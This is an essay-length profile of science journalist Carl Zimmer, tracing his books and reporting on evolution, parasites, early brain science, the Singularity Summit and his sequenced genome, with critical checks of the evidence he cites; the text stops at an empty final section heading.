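# Carl Zimmer: science journalist and author on evolution, minds and AI

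## Yale, Discover and the first books on evolution, 1987 to 2001

Carl Zimmer (born 1966) is an American science journalist who writes mostly about evolution and other areas of biology. He has reported for The New York Times since 2004 and has had a column there since 2013. His fifteen books cover subjects including parasites, viruses, heredity and the history of brain science. New York magazine called him "the country's most respected science journalist", a description Zimmer quotes in his own biography. About 400 courses use the evolution textbook he wrote with the biologist Douglas Emlen. A tapeworm, *Acanthobothrium zimmeri*, is named after him.

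### An English graduate at Discover

Zimmer graduated magna cum laude from Yale in 1987 with a degree in English. He said in Scientific American's *Probing the Passions of Science* that he would have taken many more science classes if they had not all met at eight in the morning. In Yale Scientific's *Into the Newsroom* (2021), he named two teachers who had guided his first attempts at writing: Peter Matthiessen, who wrote about nature, and the poet and essayist Vicki Hearne. At the time he was reading Melville, Faulkner and Twain and had vague ideas of writing fiction, and in 1989 he won a fiction award from a literary magazine.

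Zimmer recalled in Yale Scientific's *An Evolving Perspective* (2012) that after college he would have taken work at any magazine, on any subject. Discover, a general-interest science monthly in New York, hired him. His CV lists him there as researcher and reporter from September 1989, associate editor from August 1991, and senior editor from September 1994 to February 1999. In interviews he has also said that he started as an assistant copy editor and then got the chance to check facts.

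One of Zimmer's early fact-checking assignments at Discover was an article on the possible health risks of power lines, and he missed a wrong number about cancer rates. The editor-in-chief, Paul Hoffman, called a staff meeting, wrote the number on a whiteboard and, as Zimmer told Scientific American, "went completely ballistic". Zimmer learned that one bad figure makes readers doubt everything after it.

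New reporters at Discover had little choice of subject, so Zimmer wrote about physics and technology, among other things. But the stories he pushed to write were usually about fossils, genes or ecology. "I say that my beat is life," he told Indre Viskontas (2013), in *Carl Zimmer – Viruses and Other Little Things*, an episode of the podcast Point of Inquiry. Evolution was the explanation that connected those subjects, so for him writing about evolution was nearly the same as writing about life. His English degree was useful too. He estimates that a quarter to a third of *Moby-Dick* is science writing, and he credits novelists with teaching him how many ways there are to tell a story.

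### Fins, limbs and whales

In biology, evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population over generations. Mutations, which are chance changes in DNA, supply new variants. Through natural selection, variants that help their carriers survive and breed become more common. Microevolution is change over generations, such as a shift in the average beak size of a finch population after a drought. Macroevolution is change in whole body plans over millions of years, such as a fin becoming a leg or a leg becoming a flipper.

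Zimmer's first book, *At the Water's Edge* (1998), is about two cases of macroevolution. Fish gave rise to tetrapods, the four-limbed animals that include frogs, lizards and people, between 350 and 400 million years ago, according to the Publishers Weekly review. Some land mammals returned to the water 40 to 50 million years ago and evolved into whales. For more than a century after Darwin, biologists mostly had to guess at the intermediate forms. By the 1990s fossil hunters had found many of them, in Greenland, Pakistan and elsewhere, and Zimmer bases his argument on those finds.

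The fish story is the more surprising of the two because the fossils indicate that legs evolved before animals walked on land. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, fingers and toes appeared on fish that still lived mainly in water, in swamps, where such fins helped them move over muddy bottoms and pick at plants. Later animals used these existing limbs to walk on land. Biologists use the term exaptation for this process, in which a structure that evolved under one set of pressures takes on a new function. It also answers an old objection to gradual evolution, that half a leg would be useless, since a limb too weak to carry an animal on land could still be useful in a swamp.

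The evidence for whales' return to the sea is a series of skeletons from different stages of the transition. One early whale, *Ambulocetus natans*, had legs and lived in what is now Pakistan about 45 million years ago. In *At the Water's Edge*, Zimmer suggests that it may have ambushed its prey as alligators do.

Zimmer opens the book in a London basement in 1839, where the anatomist Richard Owen is glaring at the carcass of a lungfish. The animal was a problem for anyone who believed in fixed kinds. A naturalist had recently caught a similar creature in the Amazon, and a curator in Vienna could not say whether it was a fish or a reptile, because it had gills, a fin and what looked like traces of a lung. Owen had faced a similar puzzle in 1832, when he argued with the French zoologist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire over the platypus, which Geoffroy prized as a bridge between egg-laying reptiles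 and mammals. Geoffroy gave in after Owen showed that platypus mothers make milk, although the platypus also lays eggs. Zimmer points out that Owen could easily have noticed the special tooth that the young use to cut their way out of the egg. Zimmer uses this kind of history throughout his work. He told Scientific American that it makes new research more exciting to read about and makes a journalist harder to impress with a press release.

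The bookseller NHBS says in its description of the book that natural selection explained microevolution but "did not fully explain macroevolution". A reader could take this to mean that large changes need some other force. Zimmer claims less in his own summary. Fossils and ecology show the circumstances in which the new bodies arose, and genetics shows some of the DNA changes behind them. Neither kind of evidence requires giving up natural selection.

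Reviewers praised the book. Harry Miller, a fellow of the Zoological Society, wrote in his Times Higher Education review, *A search for whales in the Sahara* (1998), that the style was a relief after Stephen Jay Gould's and that the account of a search for early tetrapods in Greenland was as exciting as a good novel. He complained only about the American English.

### Parasites that change their hosts

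Zimmer left the Discover staff in February 1999 to write books and freelance articles. In *Parasite Rex*, published in 2000, he argues that parasites are among the most sophisticated organisms alive, disputing the Victorian zoologist Ray Lankester and a long tradition of biologists who treated them as degenerate. Lankester's example was *Sacculina*, a barnacle that begins life as a swimming larva with legs and eyespots and ends it as a mass of roots inside a crab.

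The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* supports his argument well. In a Discover article published the same year as the book, Zimmer (2000) describes how the barnacle castrates the crab and stops it from moulting, so that the crab's food feeds the parasite. The parasite then forms a knob exactly where a female crab would carry her eggs. The crab grooms the knob and, when the barnacle's larvae are ready, bobs in the current and waves its claws to send them off. Infected males also do this, having grown the wide abdomen of a female.

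Other parasites need several hosts in turn, which zoologists took a long time to establish. In the 1850s the German doctor Friedrich Küchenmeister fed foxes forty bladder worms, small cysts from rabbit meat, and a few weeks later found thirty-five tapeworms in the foxes. The cyst was the young form of the worm, which matures after a predator eats its host. He later proved the same for humans by slipping bladder worms into a condemned prisoner's soup, which disgusted his colleagues. Such a parasite benefits from anything that makes its first host easier to catch, so natural selection should favour traits that have this effect. Biologists call the result host manipulation.

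The best-known test in Zimmer's account took place in the salt marshes of southern California, where a parasitic flatworm, or fluke, called *Euhaplorchis californiensis* lives. Shorebirds pass the fluke's eggs in their droppings, and horn snails eat them. The flukes castrate the snail and produce swimming larvae, which find a killifish and settle by the hundred on the surface of its brain. They can mature only after a bird eats the fish. Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, asked whether infected fish behave differently and whether birds catch more of them.

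To answer the first question, they put fish from an infected marsh and fish from a fluke-free slough into one aquarium. They watched each fish for half an hour without knowing which kind it was, and dissected it afterwards. The 18 infected fish averaged 21 conspicuous acts, such as darting to the surface, rolling to flash a pale side, or shimmying. The six uninfected fish averaged 5.3.

For the second they built two pens in a lagoon and stocked each with 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish. Netting kept birds out of one pen, and herons and egrets fished in the other. After twenty days the researchers counted the survivors:

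| Fish | Netted pen | Open pen | Estimated eaten by birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 95 to 91 | 95 to 44 | 47 of 91 |
| Uninfected | 53 to 50 | 53 to 49 | 1 of 50 |

The losses in the netted pen are an estimate of how many fish escaped or died of other causes, and the last column subtracts them. Those proportions still understate the difference in risk, because infected fish became scarcer as the birds ate them. Lafferty and Morris therefore simulated the catches one at a time and estimated that an infected fish faced 31 times the risk of an uninfected one.

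That number calls for caution. The birds took only one uninfected fish, and if they had taken two, the ratio would have dropped by roughly half. Lafferty and Morris report that it falls to about ten assuming no fish escaped or died naturally. They had also tried and failed to infect fish in the laboratory, so the infected and uninfected fish came from different places and might have differed in other ways. Every infected fish also carried a second species of fluke in its liver.

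Their answer to the worry about different places is good. Among fish from the infected marsh alone, those with more flukes on the brain behaved more oddly, and birds took an estimated 37 of the 46 most heavily infected fish, compared with 10 of the 45 others. Differences between the places would not produce that pattern. It is reasonable to conclude that infection puts these fish at greater risk, though how much greater is far less certain.

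In the Discover article, Zimmer wrote that birds were 30 times more likely to take an infected fish and did not mention the lower estimate. He also wrote that all 42 aquarium fish came from one marsh, when 12 came from elsewhere and the researchers scored only 24. The article then relies heavily on the ratio. The ecologist Armand Kuris asked whether the marsh could support so many birds if food were 30 times harder to get, and Zimmer soon suggested that parasites may rule the world. Kirkus Reviews also gave the figure in its review of *Parasite Rex*. An experiment in one pen, over less than three weeks, can show that birds prefer infected fish, but not how many birds a marsh would have without flukes.

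The general idea of host manipulation has held up well, though some of the claims have narrowed. The book's other famous case is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that has to get from rats into cats. Publishers Weekly wrote in 2000 that the infection makes rats "fearless". The course notes *host manipulation by parasites* cite experiments from 2007 to 2011 that suggest a more specific effect, with infected rats attracted to the urine of cats but not of other animals. The notes also list a proposed link between *Toxoplasma* and mental disorders in humans, followed by two question marks.

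### Darwin for a television audience

*Evolution: The Triumph of an Idea* (2001) was commissioned as the companion volume to a series on PBS, the American public broadcaster. Unlike Zimmer's two earlier books, which followed particular puzzles, it had to cover the whole subject of evolution, and it does so in four parts.

The first part follows Darwin from the voyage of the Beagle to *On the Origin of Species*, then turns to the age of the Earth and the discovery of genes. The second covers the tree of life, the origin of new body plans (the walking fish and whales return here) and mass extinction. The third covers coevolution, in which species evolve in response to each other, as flowers and pollinators or parasites and hosts do. It includes the hypothesis that sex persists because shuffling genes in every generation helps offspring resist evolving parasites. The last part covers human origins,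 language and religion.

An objection from Darwin's time, to which he had no good reply, shows how the book handles difficulties. Most Victorians thought that inheritance worked by blending, so that a child was an average of its parents. This would be a problem for natural selection because, under random mating, blending halves the variance of a trait (the spread of values around the average) in each generation. After ten generations less than a thousandth of the variance would be left, and any useful new trait would be diluted long before selection could spread it.

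Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, which Darwin never knew about, showed that traits pass down in discrete units, now called genes. A variant can be hidden in one generation and reappear undiluted in the next, so variation survives for selection to act on. In the twentieth century, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright worked out the mathematics that joined Mendel's genes to Darwin's selection. Zimmer recounts this history, then describes field studies of guppies and Galápagos finches in which biologists have observed selection.

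The religious objection mattered more to many American viewers, and Zimmer addresses it in the final chapter, "What about God?". He answers it largely by example. Asa Gray, the botanist who championed Darwin in the United States, was a committed Christian, and the biologist Kenneth Miller finds evolution compatible with his Catholicism. These examples show that a person can believe in both God and evolution, but they do not settle whether the two beliefs are logically compatible.

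The reviews Zimmer chose to quote are favorable. Scientific American called the book "as fine a book as one will find on the subject". Discover named it one of the best books of 2001, though this counts for a little less because Zimmer used to work there. New Scientist did the same for the British edition a year later. The book came out again in 2006 with a new introduction.

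## Brains, viruses and the Singularity Summit, 2002 to 2012

*Evolution* ended with human origins, language and religion, and Zimmer's next big subject was the brain. He won a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2002 and published *Soul Made Flesh*, a history of early brain science, in 2004. That year he also reviewed Diane Ackerman's *Alchemy of the Mind* and Dean Hamer's *The God Gene*.

### How the soul moved into the brain

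For most of European history, according to Tyler (2004) in *Soul made flesh*, a review for the Journal of Clinical Investigation, physicians believed that the soul lived in the heart and liver. They thought the body distilled it from the blood into the ventricles, the hollow chambers inside the brain, and that the surrounding tissue mattered only because it held the chambers up. The seventeenth-century philosopher Henry More considered this tissue no more capable of thought than "a cake of suet or a bowl of curds".

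Zimmer argues in *Soul Made Flesh* that a group of men in Oxford overturned this picture, and that people have since lived in what he calls the Neurocentric Age, with the brain at the centre of how they understand themselves. The group's leader was Thomas Willis, a short, stammering physician who in 1662 was dissecting heads in a house on Merton Street. Richard Lower did much of the cutting, and Christopher Wren, not yet an architect, made the drawings.

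Much of their success came from better technique. A fresh brain is about as firm as butter and falls apart when cut. The chemist Robert Boyle had found that alcohol makes it as firm as boiled egg, which let Willis study its fine structure. He and Lower also injected substances into the brain's arteries and traced them deep into the tissue, and they soon decided that the ventricles were less important than people had thought. Willis wrote three books about the brain. The first described the brain and nerves as one system, the second traced epilepsy, convulsions and hysteria to the brain, and the third located the soul in the brain. He also coined the word "neurology".

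In his first chapter, Zimmer shows that Greeks had put the mind in the head long before Willis. Alcmaeon connected the senses to the brain around 500 BC, and Plato placed the reasoning soul there. But they imagined spirits in the body and knew nothing about nerves. Willis tried to explain how particular structures could form memories or produce dreams, which is much closer to what a neuroscientist does now. The neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington called him "the inventor of the nervous system", a phrase that the DNA Learning Center's *History of Neuroscience* treats as an interesting exaggeration.

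Willis moved memory, imagination and passion into the brain, but not the whole soul. He gave humans a bodily soul like that of animals and kept an immaterial, rational one as well. Zimmer doesn't present him as a modern scientist. Some of the Oxford men were alchemists who hoped to talk to angels. Zimmer writes that the group's claims were fairly often false, and that people often accepted them because they wanted a new source of order after a civil war. He compares today's maps of the brain to early charts of the New World, with odd coastlines and empty interiors, and thinks the large trade in brain drugs hides how little anyone knows about the brain.

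### Moral choices in a scanner

The last chapter of *Soul Made Flesh* covers brain scanning and has a part called "Morals and neurons". Zimmer wrote about that subject for Discover in *Whose Life Would You Save?* (2004), an article about Joshua Greene, a philosopher who had turned to brain research at Princeton.

Greene wanted to know why people answer two similar questions differently. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people would flip the switch. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would refuse, although the number of deaths is the same.

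Greene and colleagues gave volunteers 60 dilemmas while a scanner measured blood oxygen in their brains, a rough sign of which regions are active. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge, some were "impersonal", like the switch, and others had no moral content. The personal ones produced more activity in regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion and less in regions linked to working memory. Volunteers who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overrule a first reaction. Greene argued that because human ancestors lived in small groups and could only hurt each other at close range, people evolved to feel more alarm at pushing somebody than at flipping a switch.

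This early evidence was thin. Each of the two rounds had nine volunteers, and the brain regions involved have functions besides emotion. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the answering times and found that the delay came largely from a few scenarios that nearly everyone had rejected immediately. The scans do support the more modest claim that people process the two kinds of dilemma differently, but they cannot show which answer is right.

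Most of Zimmer's writing on the brain in the following years was shorter. His blog, The Loom, which he started in September 2003, won a science journalism award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science the next year. Discover hosted it from 2008 and National Geographic from 2012 to 2017. *Microcosm* (2008) was about what biologists have learned about life from the bacterium *E. coli*. Two e-books called *Brain Cuttings* (2010 and 2011) collected his articles on the brain. One chapter of the first began as an article for Playboy about a conference in New York, and Scientific American republished it online.

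### Kurzweil's curves and the flu

The conference was the Singularity Summit. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, when he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The Singularity Institute, an AI research and advocacy organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded the yearly meeting in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page. The organisers held the first three summits around San Francisco and moved the event to the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan in 2009.

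In *Can You Live Forever?*, Zimmer says he went to the Singularity Summit as a curious sceptic with "a strong immune defense against hype". He describes fierce applause for Kurzweil and a few people standing to clap in slow motion. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) saw a cooler response at one of Kurzweil's appearances, where a few people tried and failed to start a standing ovation.

Kurzweil bases his argument on graphs he plotted of the power of computers, the speed of DNA sequencing and the growth of the internet. All of them rose exponentially, meaning that they multiplied by a similar factor in each period. People tend to expect steady addition. Thirty steps of one take you to 30, Kurzweil told the audience, and thirty exponential steps take you to a billion. He was counting doublings, and two multiplied by itself thirty times is about 1.07 billion. He calls the pattern the law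 of accelerating returns. He concludes from it that machines will soon overtake the brain, that people will merge with them, and that medicine will enable many people alive today to survive until then.

Zimmer checked the argument against Kurzweil's past forecasts, which had been accurate about computers but not about medicine. In 1990 Kurzweil said that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1999 he said that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, but Zimmer pointed out that hundreds of thousands of Americans were still dying of each.

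He is right that the treatments hadn't arrived, but he understates medicine's contribution. He writes that the death rate from heart disease was "somewhat lower" than in 1950, mainly because of low-tech measures such as stopping smoking. The age-adjusted American rate had dropped by about two-thirds. Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that treatment accounted for about half the fall in coronary deaths between 1980 and 2000.

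Flu is a better test because genome sequencing was one of Kurzweil's own examples. Swine flu was spreading through New York during the conference. Sequencing a flu virus's whole genome had once been a huge project but now cost a few hundred dollars. By October 2009, a single American programme had collected 4,087 flu genomes. Yet New Yorkers could still only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine. Swine flu killed 12,470 people in the United States in 2009 and 2010.

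Zimmer makes the same point with the human genome. Kurzweil mocked the sceptics who had thought scientists would never finish sequencing it. Scientists did finish, but they found about 20,000 protein-coding genes, many with unknown functions, instead of the 100,000 they had expected. Some people had promised cures for most diseases, but in most cases researchers found many genes that each raised a person's risk by a barely measurable amount. Zimmer concludes that understanding doesn't keep pace with "technological horsepower". The cost of sequencing doesn't measure progress in working out what the sequences do.

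On the second day of the summit, according to IEET's *Singularity Summit Coverage*, a speaker replying to critics called for a rapid response system that could produce a cure for a new virus within hours or days, as programmers do for computer viruses. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus, and vaccine makers worked directly from it. That November Zimmer reported in The New York Times that Pfizer's vaccine was more than 90 percent effective in early data. Cheap sequencing had helped against a pandemic eleven years after the summit, sooner than a reader in 2010 might have guessed, although the work took ten months.

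Zimmer is most critical of Kurzweil's health advice. Kurzweil's book *Transcend* recommends 500 milligrams of vitamin C a day and cites a small study of cells in dishes as evidence that it helps against cancer. Zimmer found a decade-long trial of 7,627 women, half taking that dose and half taking a placebo, in which the vitamin did nothing to prevent cancer.

### Uploading a mind

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the most extreme promise of the conference, moving a mind into a computer. He asked whether the uploaded mind would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He saw no reason why it wouldn't be conscious, since he thinks there is no difference in principle between neurons and silicon. Being the same person can't depend on keeping the same atoms, because neurons replace their molecules all the time. Chalmers thought the safest route was to replace the brain one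 neuron at a time while staying conscious throughout.

For people who die first, Chalmers offered what he called the Buddhist view, that everyone loses consciousness at night and each waking is a bit like the start of a new person. If that is good enough for ordinary survival, then rebuilding someone from a scan is good enough too. One weakness of this comparison is that only one person wakes up in the morning, while a computer could run the same scan twice. Two separate minds can't both be the one person who went to sleep, so someone who holds Chalmers's view has to say either that identity isn't what matters in survival or that copies change the case.

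Anders Sandberg of Oxford spoke about the engineering of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a software model that behaves as the original did. Sandberg thought the scan would have to show details a few nanometres across. The finest resolution Zimmer could find was 160 nanometres, achieved by a group at Texas A&M. The group scanned pieces of mouse brain the size of a grain of rice, which they had to stain, harden in plastic and shave away layer by layer.

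Sandberg did not think the software would have to track every atom, because neurons are fairly predictable. A Swedish group led by Mikael Djurfeldt had already simulated 22 million neurons with 11 billion connections, and the model behaved much like real brain tissue. Zimmer says the human brain has several hundred times more neurons than that, but by his own figure of 100 billion it has about 4,500 times more. Sandberg still expected a whole emulation within a few decades. He thought it would probably have a mind, but admitted he had no evidence. Randal Koene, who spoke next, wanted emulations for testing drugs and for uploading, which he saw as the liberation of the species.

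Zimmer then called Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, who told him, "This is not going to happen." Sporns knew the difficulties from his own work. He and his colleagues had mapped the long fibres between 1,000 regions of the brain and found that a few regions act as hubs, as in the internet. In 2009 they built a computer model of that network, let signals spread through it, and saw waves like those in a resting brain. Sporns expected such models to improve a great deal but thought the idea that one could capture an individual's mind was ridiculous.

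He instead saw experiments on simulated brains as a possible way to find the rules that any thinking network has to follow, as engineers needed some physics before they could design an aeroplane. Researchers could then use those rules to build machines that think somewhat like people. IBM had just won a military contract for a system of about 100 million artificial neurons that would run a robot at the level of a cat. "That is going to happen," Sporns said. Zimmer had hoped for a debunking, but he wrote that humanlike cognition in robots was only a matter of time.

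### The sceptics who didn't laugh

Other scientists surprised him in the same way. Martha Farah, who studied drugs people take to sharpen their thinking, said some of her colleagues were too quick to dismiss the Singularity. She suspected that pills such as Adderall were preparing people to accept bigger changes to their brains, although the pills seemed to help average performers most and top performers hardly at all.

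Ed Boyden of MIT used a virus to carry an algal gene into neurons, which made the neurons fire in response to light. Blind mice with the gene in their eyes found the lit platform in a water maze almost as often as healthy mice did. Boyden expected to treat disease this way and did not expect healthy people to want brain implants for a long time. His forecast has held up. In 2021, Boyden and a group of doctors reported that a similar treatment had let a blind man locate objects on a table while wearing special goggles.

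Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, met Zimmer in the line for the men's room and told him not to believe the last talk, in which a computer scientist had promised humanlike AI within about ten years. Marcus had written a book, *Kluge*, on the design flaws that evolution left in the human brain. A computer can always find a file because it keeps it in a fixed place, but a brain stores memories in a web of associations and may not recall one until the right cue, such as the taste of a cookie, brings it back.

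Marcus argued that a faulty memory was a good place to start improving the brain, perhaps with an implant that worked like an onboard phone. Zimmer had assumed he would say the brain could not be improved. Marcus worried that if researchers used what they learned from brains to write better programs, they might build a machine that could increase its own intelligence without help. "There are going to be machines that are cleverer than we are," he told Zimmer, and he thought people should start planning for them whether or not anyone then alive would see them.

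Zimmer wrote that he had not drunk the Kool-Aid but had "taken a sip". He rejected Kurzweil's timetable, arguing that nobody would get cybernetic immortality in the next few decades because the brain was too mysterious and computers were too crude. But even the most conservative scientists he met described a future of enhancing drugs and lifelong implants that unsettled him, and he agreed with Marcus about the need to prepare.

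### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Zimmer and Sporns are still right about uploading. In April 2012 Zimmer and the radio host Robert Krulwich moderated a debate at Columbia University on whether the brain's wiring makes us who we are. One of the debaters, Sebastian Seung, later led the Princeton team in the MICrONS project, which in 2025 published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The map covers about 84,000 neurons and more than 500 million connections, and the images show details down to 4 nanometres in two of the three dimensions. That is about the resolution Sandberg had asked for, and a huge advance on 160.

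But the sample is roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. The images take up 1.6 petabytes, and at that rate a human brain would need about two billion terabytes. The researchers also recorded tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, and trained a model that predicts how such neurons respond to new videos. The model is a good one, but it covers only a piece of visual cortex and is far from an emulation of a whole mouse.

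Vinge's thirty-year forecast of superhuman intelligence had not come true by 2023, and Marcus was right to doubt that anyone would have humanlike AI by 2019. By late 2026, however, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and doing a good deal of the programming at the companies that build them. Sporns was right about the direction of machine intelligence but mostly wrong about how engineers would achieve it. They trained large artificial networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, and drew very little on maps or simulations of real brains. Kurzweil's promise of immortality is no better supported now than it was at the summit. Of everything Zimmer heard there, Marcus's advice to plan for cleverer machines has held up best.

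### "Our Viral Future"

Zimmer returned to the summit as a speaker in October 2012, in San Francisco, and talked about viruses. Mic's *Human Immortality* describes a weekend of predictions that everyone would live forever and that people would merge with machines. MIRI lists no other talk by Zimmer at any of the seven summits.

The talk drew on *A Planet of Viruses* (2011), a short book that grew out of a project, funded by the National Institutes of Health, to teach students about virology. In *Our Viral Future*, Zimmer (2012) wrote that he covered how deadly new outbreaks may emerge, how people may use viruses in technology and medicine, and how many viruses there are. In *Singularity Summit 2012*, xandeloras (2012) reposted the organisers' description, which has Zimmer urging people to find uses for viruses "instead of trying to eradicate them". That wording fits badly with a talk that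 began with deadly outbreaks.

He had given a fuller version of the science the year before in *Viral Time* (Zimmer, 2011), a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco. He put the number of viruses on Earth at about 10^31 and said that a stack of them would reach 100 million light years. The arithmetic works if a typical virus is about 100 nanometres across, because the stack is then 10^24 metres tall and a light year is a little under 10^16 metres.

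Viruses also evolve about 10,000 times faster than people, partly because they make many errors when copying their genes and partly because different strains swap genes when they infect the same cell. That is how a new flu can appear suddenly. Some viruses stay in the body after the illness ends. Chickenpox passes in days, but its virus can remain in the nerves for decades and come back as shingles.

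Most of the uses he described for viruses had already evolved in nature. About 8 percent of human DNA comes from old viruses, and some of those genes now help to build the placenta. Viruses kill half of the bacteria in the oceans every day, which affects how much carbon sinks to the bottom, and they carry photosynthesis genes from one microbe to another. Zimmer suggested that people might one day use such viruses to alter the atmosphere. This was more than a decade before researchers used AI to design working viruses. He also described a proposal that giant viruses are a fourth domain of life, alongside bacteria, archaea and the group that includes animals and plants. Later comparisons of their genes mostly contradict the proposal and suggest that giant viruses descend from smaller ones that picked up genes from their hosts.

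## The New York Times column, teaching and later books, 2013 to 2025

Zimmer's weekly New York Times column, Matter, began on May 9, 2013, seven months after his talk at the Singularity Summit. He had reviewed books for the paper since 2001 and reported for it since 2004. Zimmer (2013) told readers of his blog that the column would appear online every Thursday, and that some columns would also run in the printed science section the next Tuesday. Raeburn (2013), in *Time Shifting New York Times Science Coverage*, was pleased to see more science in the paper but suspected that fewer people would notice it on a Thursday.

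The first column was about the 17-year cicadas then emerging in the eastern United States, and the second was about genes that changed as wolves became dogs. In October, *Naming Our Ancestors* (Zimmer, 2013) introduced a column on five skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, all about 1.8 million years old. The skulls look different enough to pass for more than one species, but the researchers who studied them argued that they differ no more than the skulls of five living people might. If so, several of the species named from early human fossils in Africa may be one variable species. Other specialists disagreed.

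Zimmer's editors had described Matter as a column about "the stuff of everything". It covered ecology, climate change and, for more than two years, Covid, but he kept returning to evolution. In June 2023 he renamed it Origins. In *Friday's Elk, June 3, 2023*, an issue of his newsletter, Zimmer (2023) gave the new tag line as "on life, species and how things came to be" and said his other stories would now run as ordinary news. In the first Origins column, he argued that the body plan of birds evolved piece by piece, starting long before any dinosaur flew. He had made a similar argument about legs in *At the Water's Edge*.

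One of his first front-page stories after the column began was about the family of Henrietta Lacks. Doctors took cancer cells from Lacks in 1951, and scientists have grown them ever since. Researchers had published the cells' genome without asking the family, who worried about what others could learn about them from it. In August 2013 the National Institutes of Health agreed to restrict access to the data and gave relatives a say in who could use it. In 2016 Zimmer published his own genome online.

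### A false alarm in Zimmer's genome

He did this for *Game of Genomes* (2016), a series for the health-news site STAT. STAT published 13 episodes in three instalments, though his CV lists eight parts. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, had read his genome for $3,100, checked it for 1,200 disorders and found nothing of clinical importance. He was relieved and then disappointed. He said in Knight Science Journalism's *Carl Zimmer's Cure for Boring Genome Syndrome* (2017) that a genome four billion years in the making couldn't be boring, so he asked for the raw data and gave them to two dozen scientists.

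Getting the data took months. Companies are wary of handing them over because they contain errors that only an expert can weed out. Even a Cornell graduate student who analysed genomes for his research could not get his own. Zimmer got his by joining a study run by Robert Green, a geneticist in Boston. The file was 70 gigabytes, too big to email, so he took it to the first laboratory by train.

A sequencing machine cannot read DNA from end to end, so Illumina broke Zimmer's into short fragments and read 1.2 billion of them. Software then matched each fragment to a reference genome, a standard human sequence that works like the picture on a jigsaw box. The fragments covered each position more than 30 times on average, so if one had an A where the others had a T, the software could discard the A as an error. The method works poorly on long repeats because the fragments there all look alike.

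The most useful finding was a false alarm about a heart condition. Green and his colleague Matthew Lebo started with Zimmer's millions of variants and kept the 81,000 in protein-coding genes. They narrowed those to the 145 that published papers had linked to a disease, and then to the 18 that no more than 5 percent of people of European descent carry. One of the 18 was in *DSG2*, a gene for a protein that holds heart cells together. Geneticists had linked the variant to cardiomyopathy, a rare condition that can kill without warning.

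In *Ancient paths of Y and X*, Zimmer (2016) recounts that the two men dismissed the variant partly because it was too common. Suppose, hypothetically, that one person in 200 carries a variant and one in 5,000 has the disease. Even if every patient carried the variant, only 4 percent of carriers could be ill. Zimmer's variant was much more common than the form of cardiomyopathy it was supposed to cause, and geneticists at Green's hospital group had already concluded from their own patients that it was probably harmless. Green called it "likely benign". The word "likely" is important because this kind of argument can rule out a variant that usually makes people ill, but not one that raises the risk a little.

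The number of variants was also uncertain. Mark Gerstein's laboratory at Yale found 3,559,137 places where a single letter of Zimmer's DNA differed from the reference, while Christopher Mason's laboratory at Weill Cornell found 3,998,314. Mason was not surprised, and said that sequencing one person twice with the same machine and software gives results that agree about 95 percent of the time at best.

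Zimmer had made the same complaint about Kurzweil's graphs, and now his own DNA was the evidence. Sequencing had become cheap, but interpreting the results still depended on judgement and flawed databases. Sequencing is harder to make useful for a healthy man, though, than for a sick patient. In 2014 Zimmer had reported on a boy with a mysterious brain inflammation. Doctors sequenced the DNA in his spinal fluid, found a bacterium that ordinary tests had missed, and cured him with penicillin.

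STAT posted the genome with the scientists' analyses. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Game of Genomes* (2017), Yale centred a data science course on it the following January.

### Heredity beyond genes

The Yale researchers had labelled their subject "Individual Z", and Zimmer used that as a chapter title in *She Has Her Mother's Laugh* (2018). In this history of heredity, he argues that people now use the word too narrowly, to mean only the genes that parents pass to children. Each cell also inherits a state from the cell that divided to make it, which is why liver cells produce more liver cells. Mothers pass microbes to their children, and people hand down languages, tools and customs, which can matter as much to a child's life as many genes do.

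The narrow view has done harm. In 1912 the psychologist Henry Goddard blamed the troubles of a poor New Jersey family on inherited "feeble-mindedness", and eugenicists used the family as a standard example for decades. Goddard paid little attention to the poverty the family also passed on, and genealogists later found that he had the family tree wrong.

The best example of inheritance without a change in genes is a flower. In the 1740s a Swedish student brought a toadflax to Linnaeus, the botanist who devised the modern system of naming species. An ordinary toadflax flower has one spur and mirror-image left and right sides, but this one was star-shaped and had five spurs. Linnaeus named it *Peloria*, from the Greek for monster.

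In 1999 Pilar Cubas, Coral Vincent and Enrico Coen compared a gene that controls the flower's symmetry in normal and monstrous plants. They found no difference in its sequence that could explain the shape. But in the monstrous plants, small chemical tags called methyl groups covered the gene and kept it switched off, and the plants passed these tags to their offspring along with the DNA. Plants that lost some of the tags grew flowers that looked closer to normal.

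This is much harder to show in people. Mammals strip most of these tags from their DNA in the early embryo and again when they make eggs and sperm. Zimmer is rightly cautious about popular claims that people inherit their grandparents' traumas this way.

Some biologists object to the wider definition. In a debate in Nature in 2014, four years before the book came out, Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues argued that evolutionary biologists already study culture and epigenetic tags, and that moving genes from the centre of the theory would play down its most predictive part. They have a point, because a child gets half of each parent's genes by rules Mendel described, but can learn a language from anyone. Zimmer is right that people inherit more than genes, but the other things don't necessarily pass down in a similar way, and a definition that covers all of them explains less about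 each.

### Tracking the vaccines

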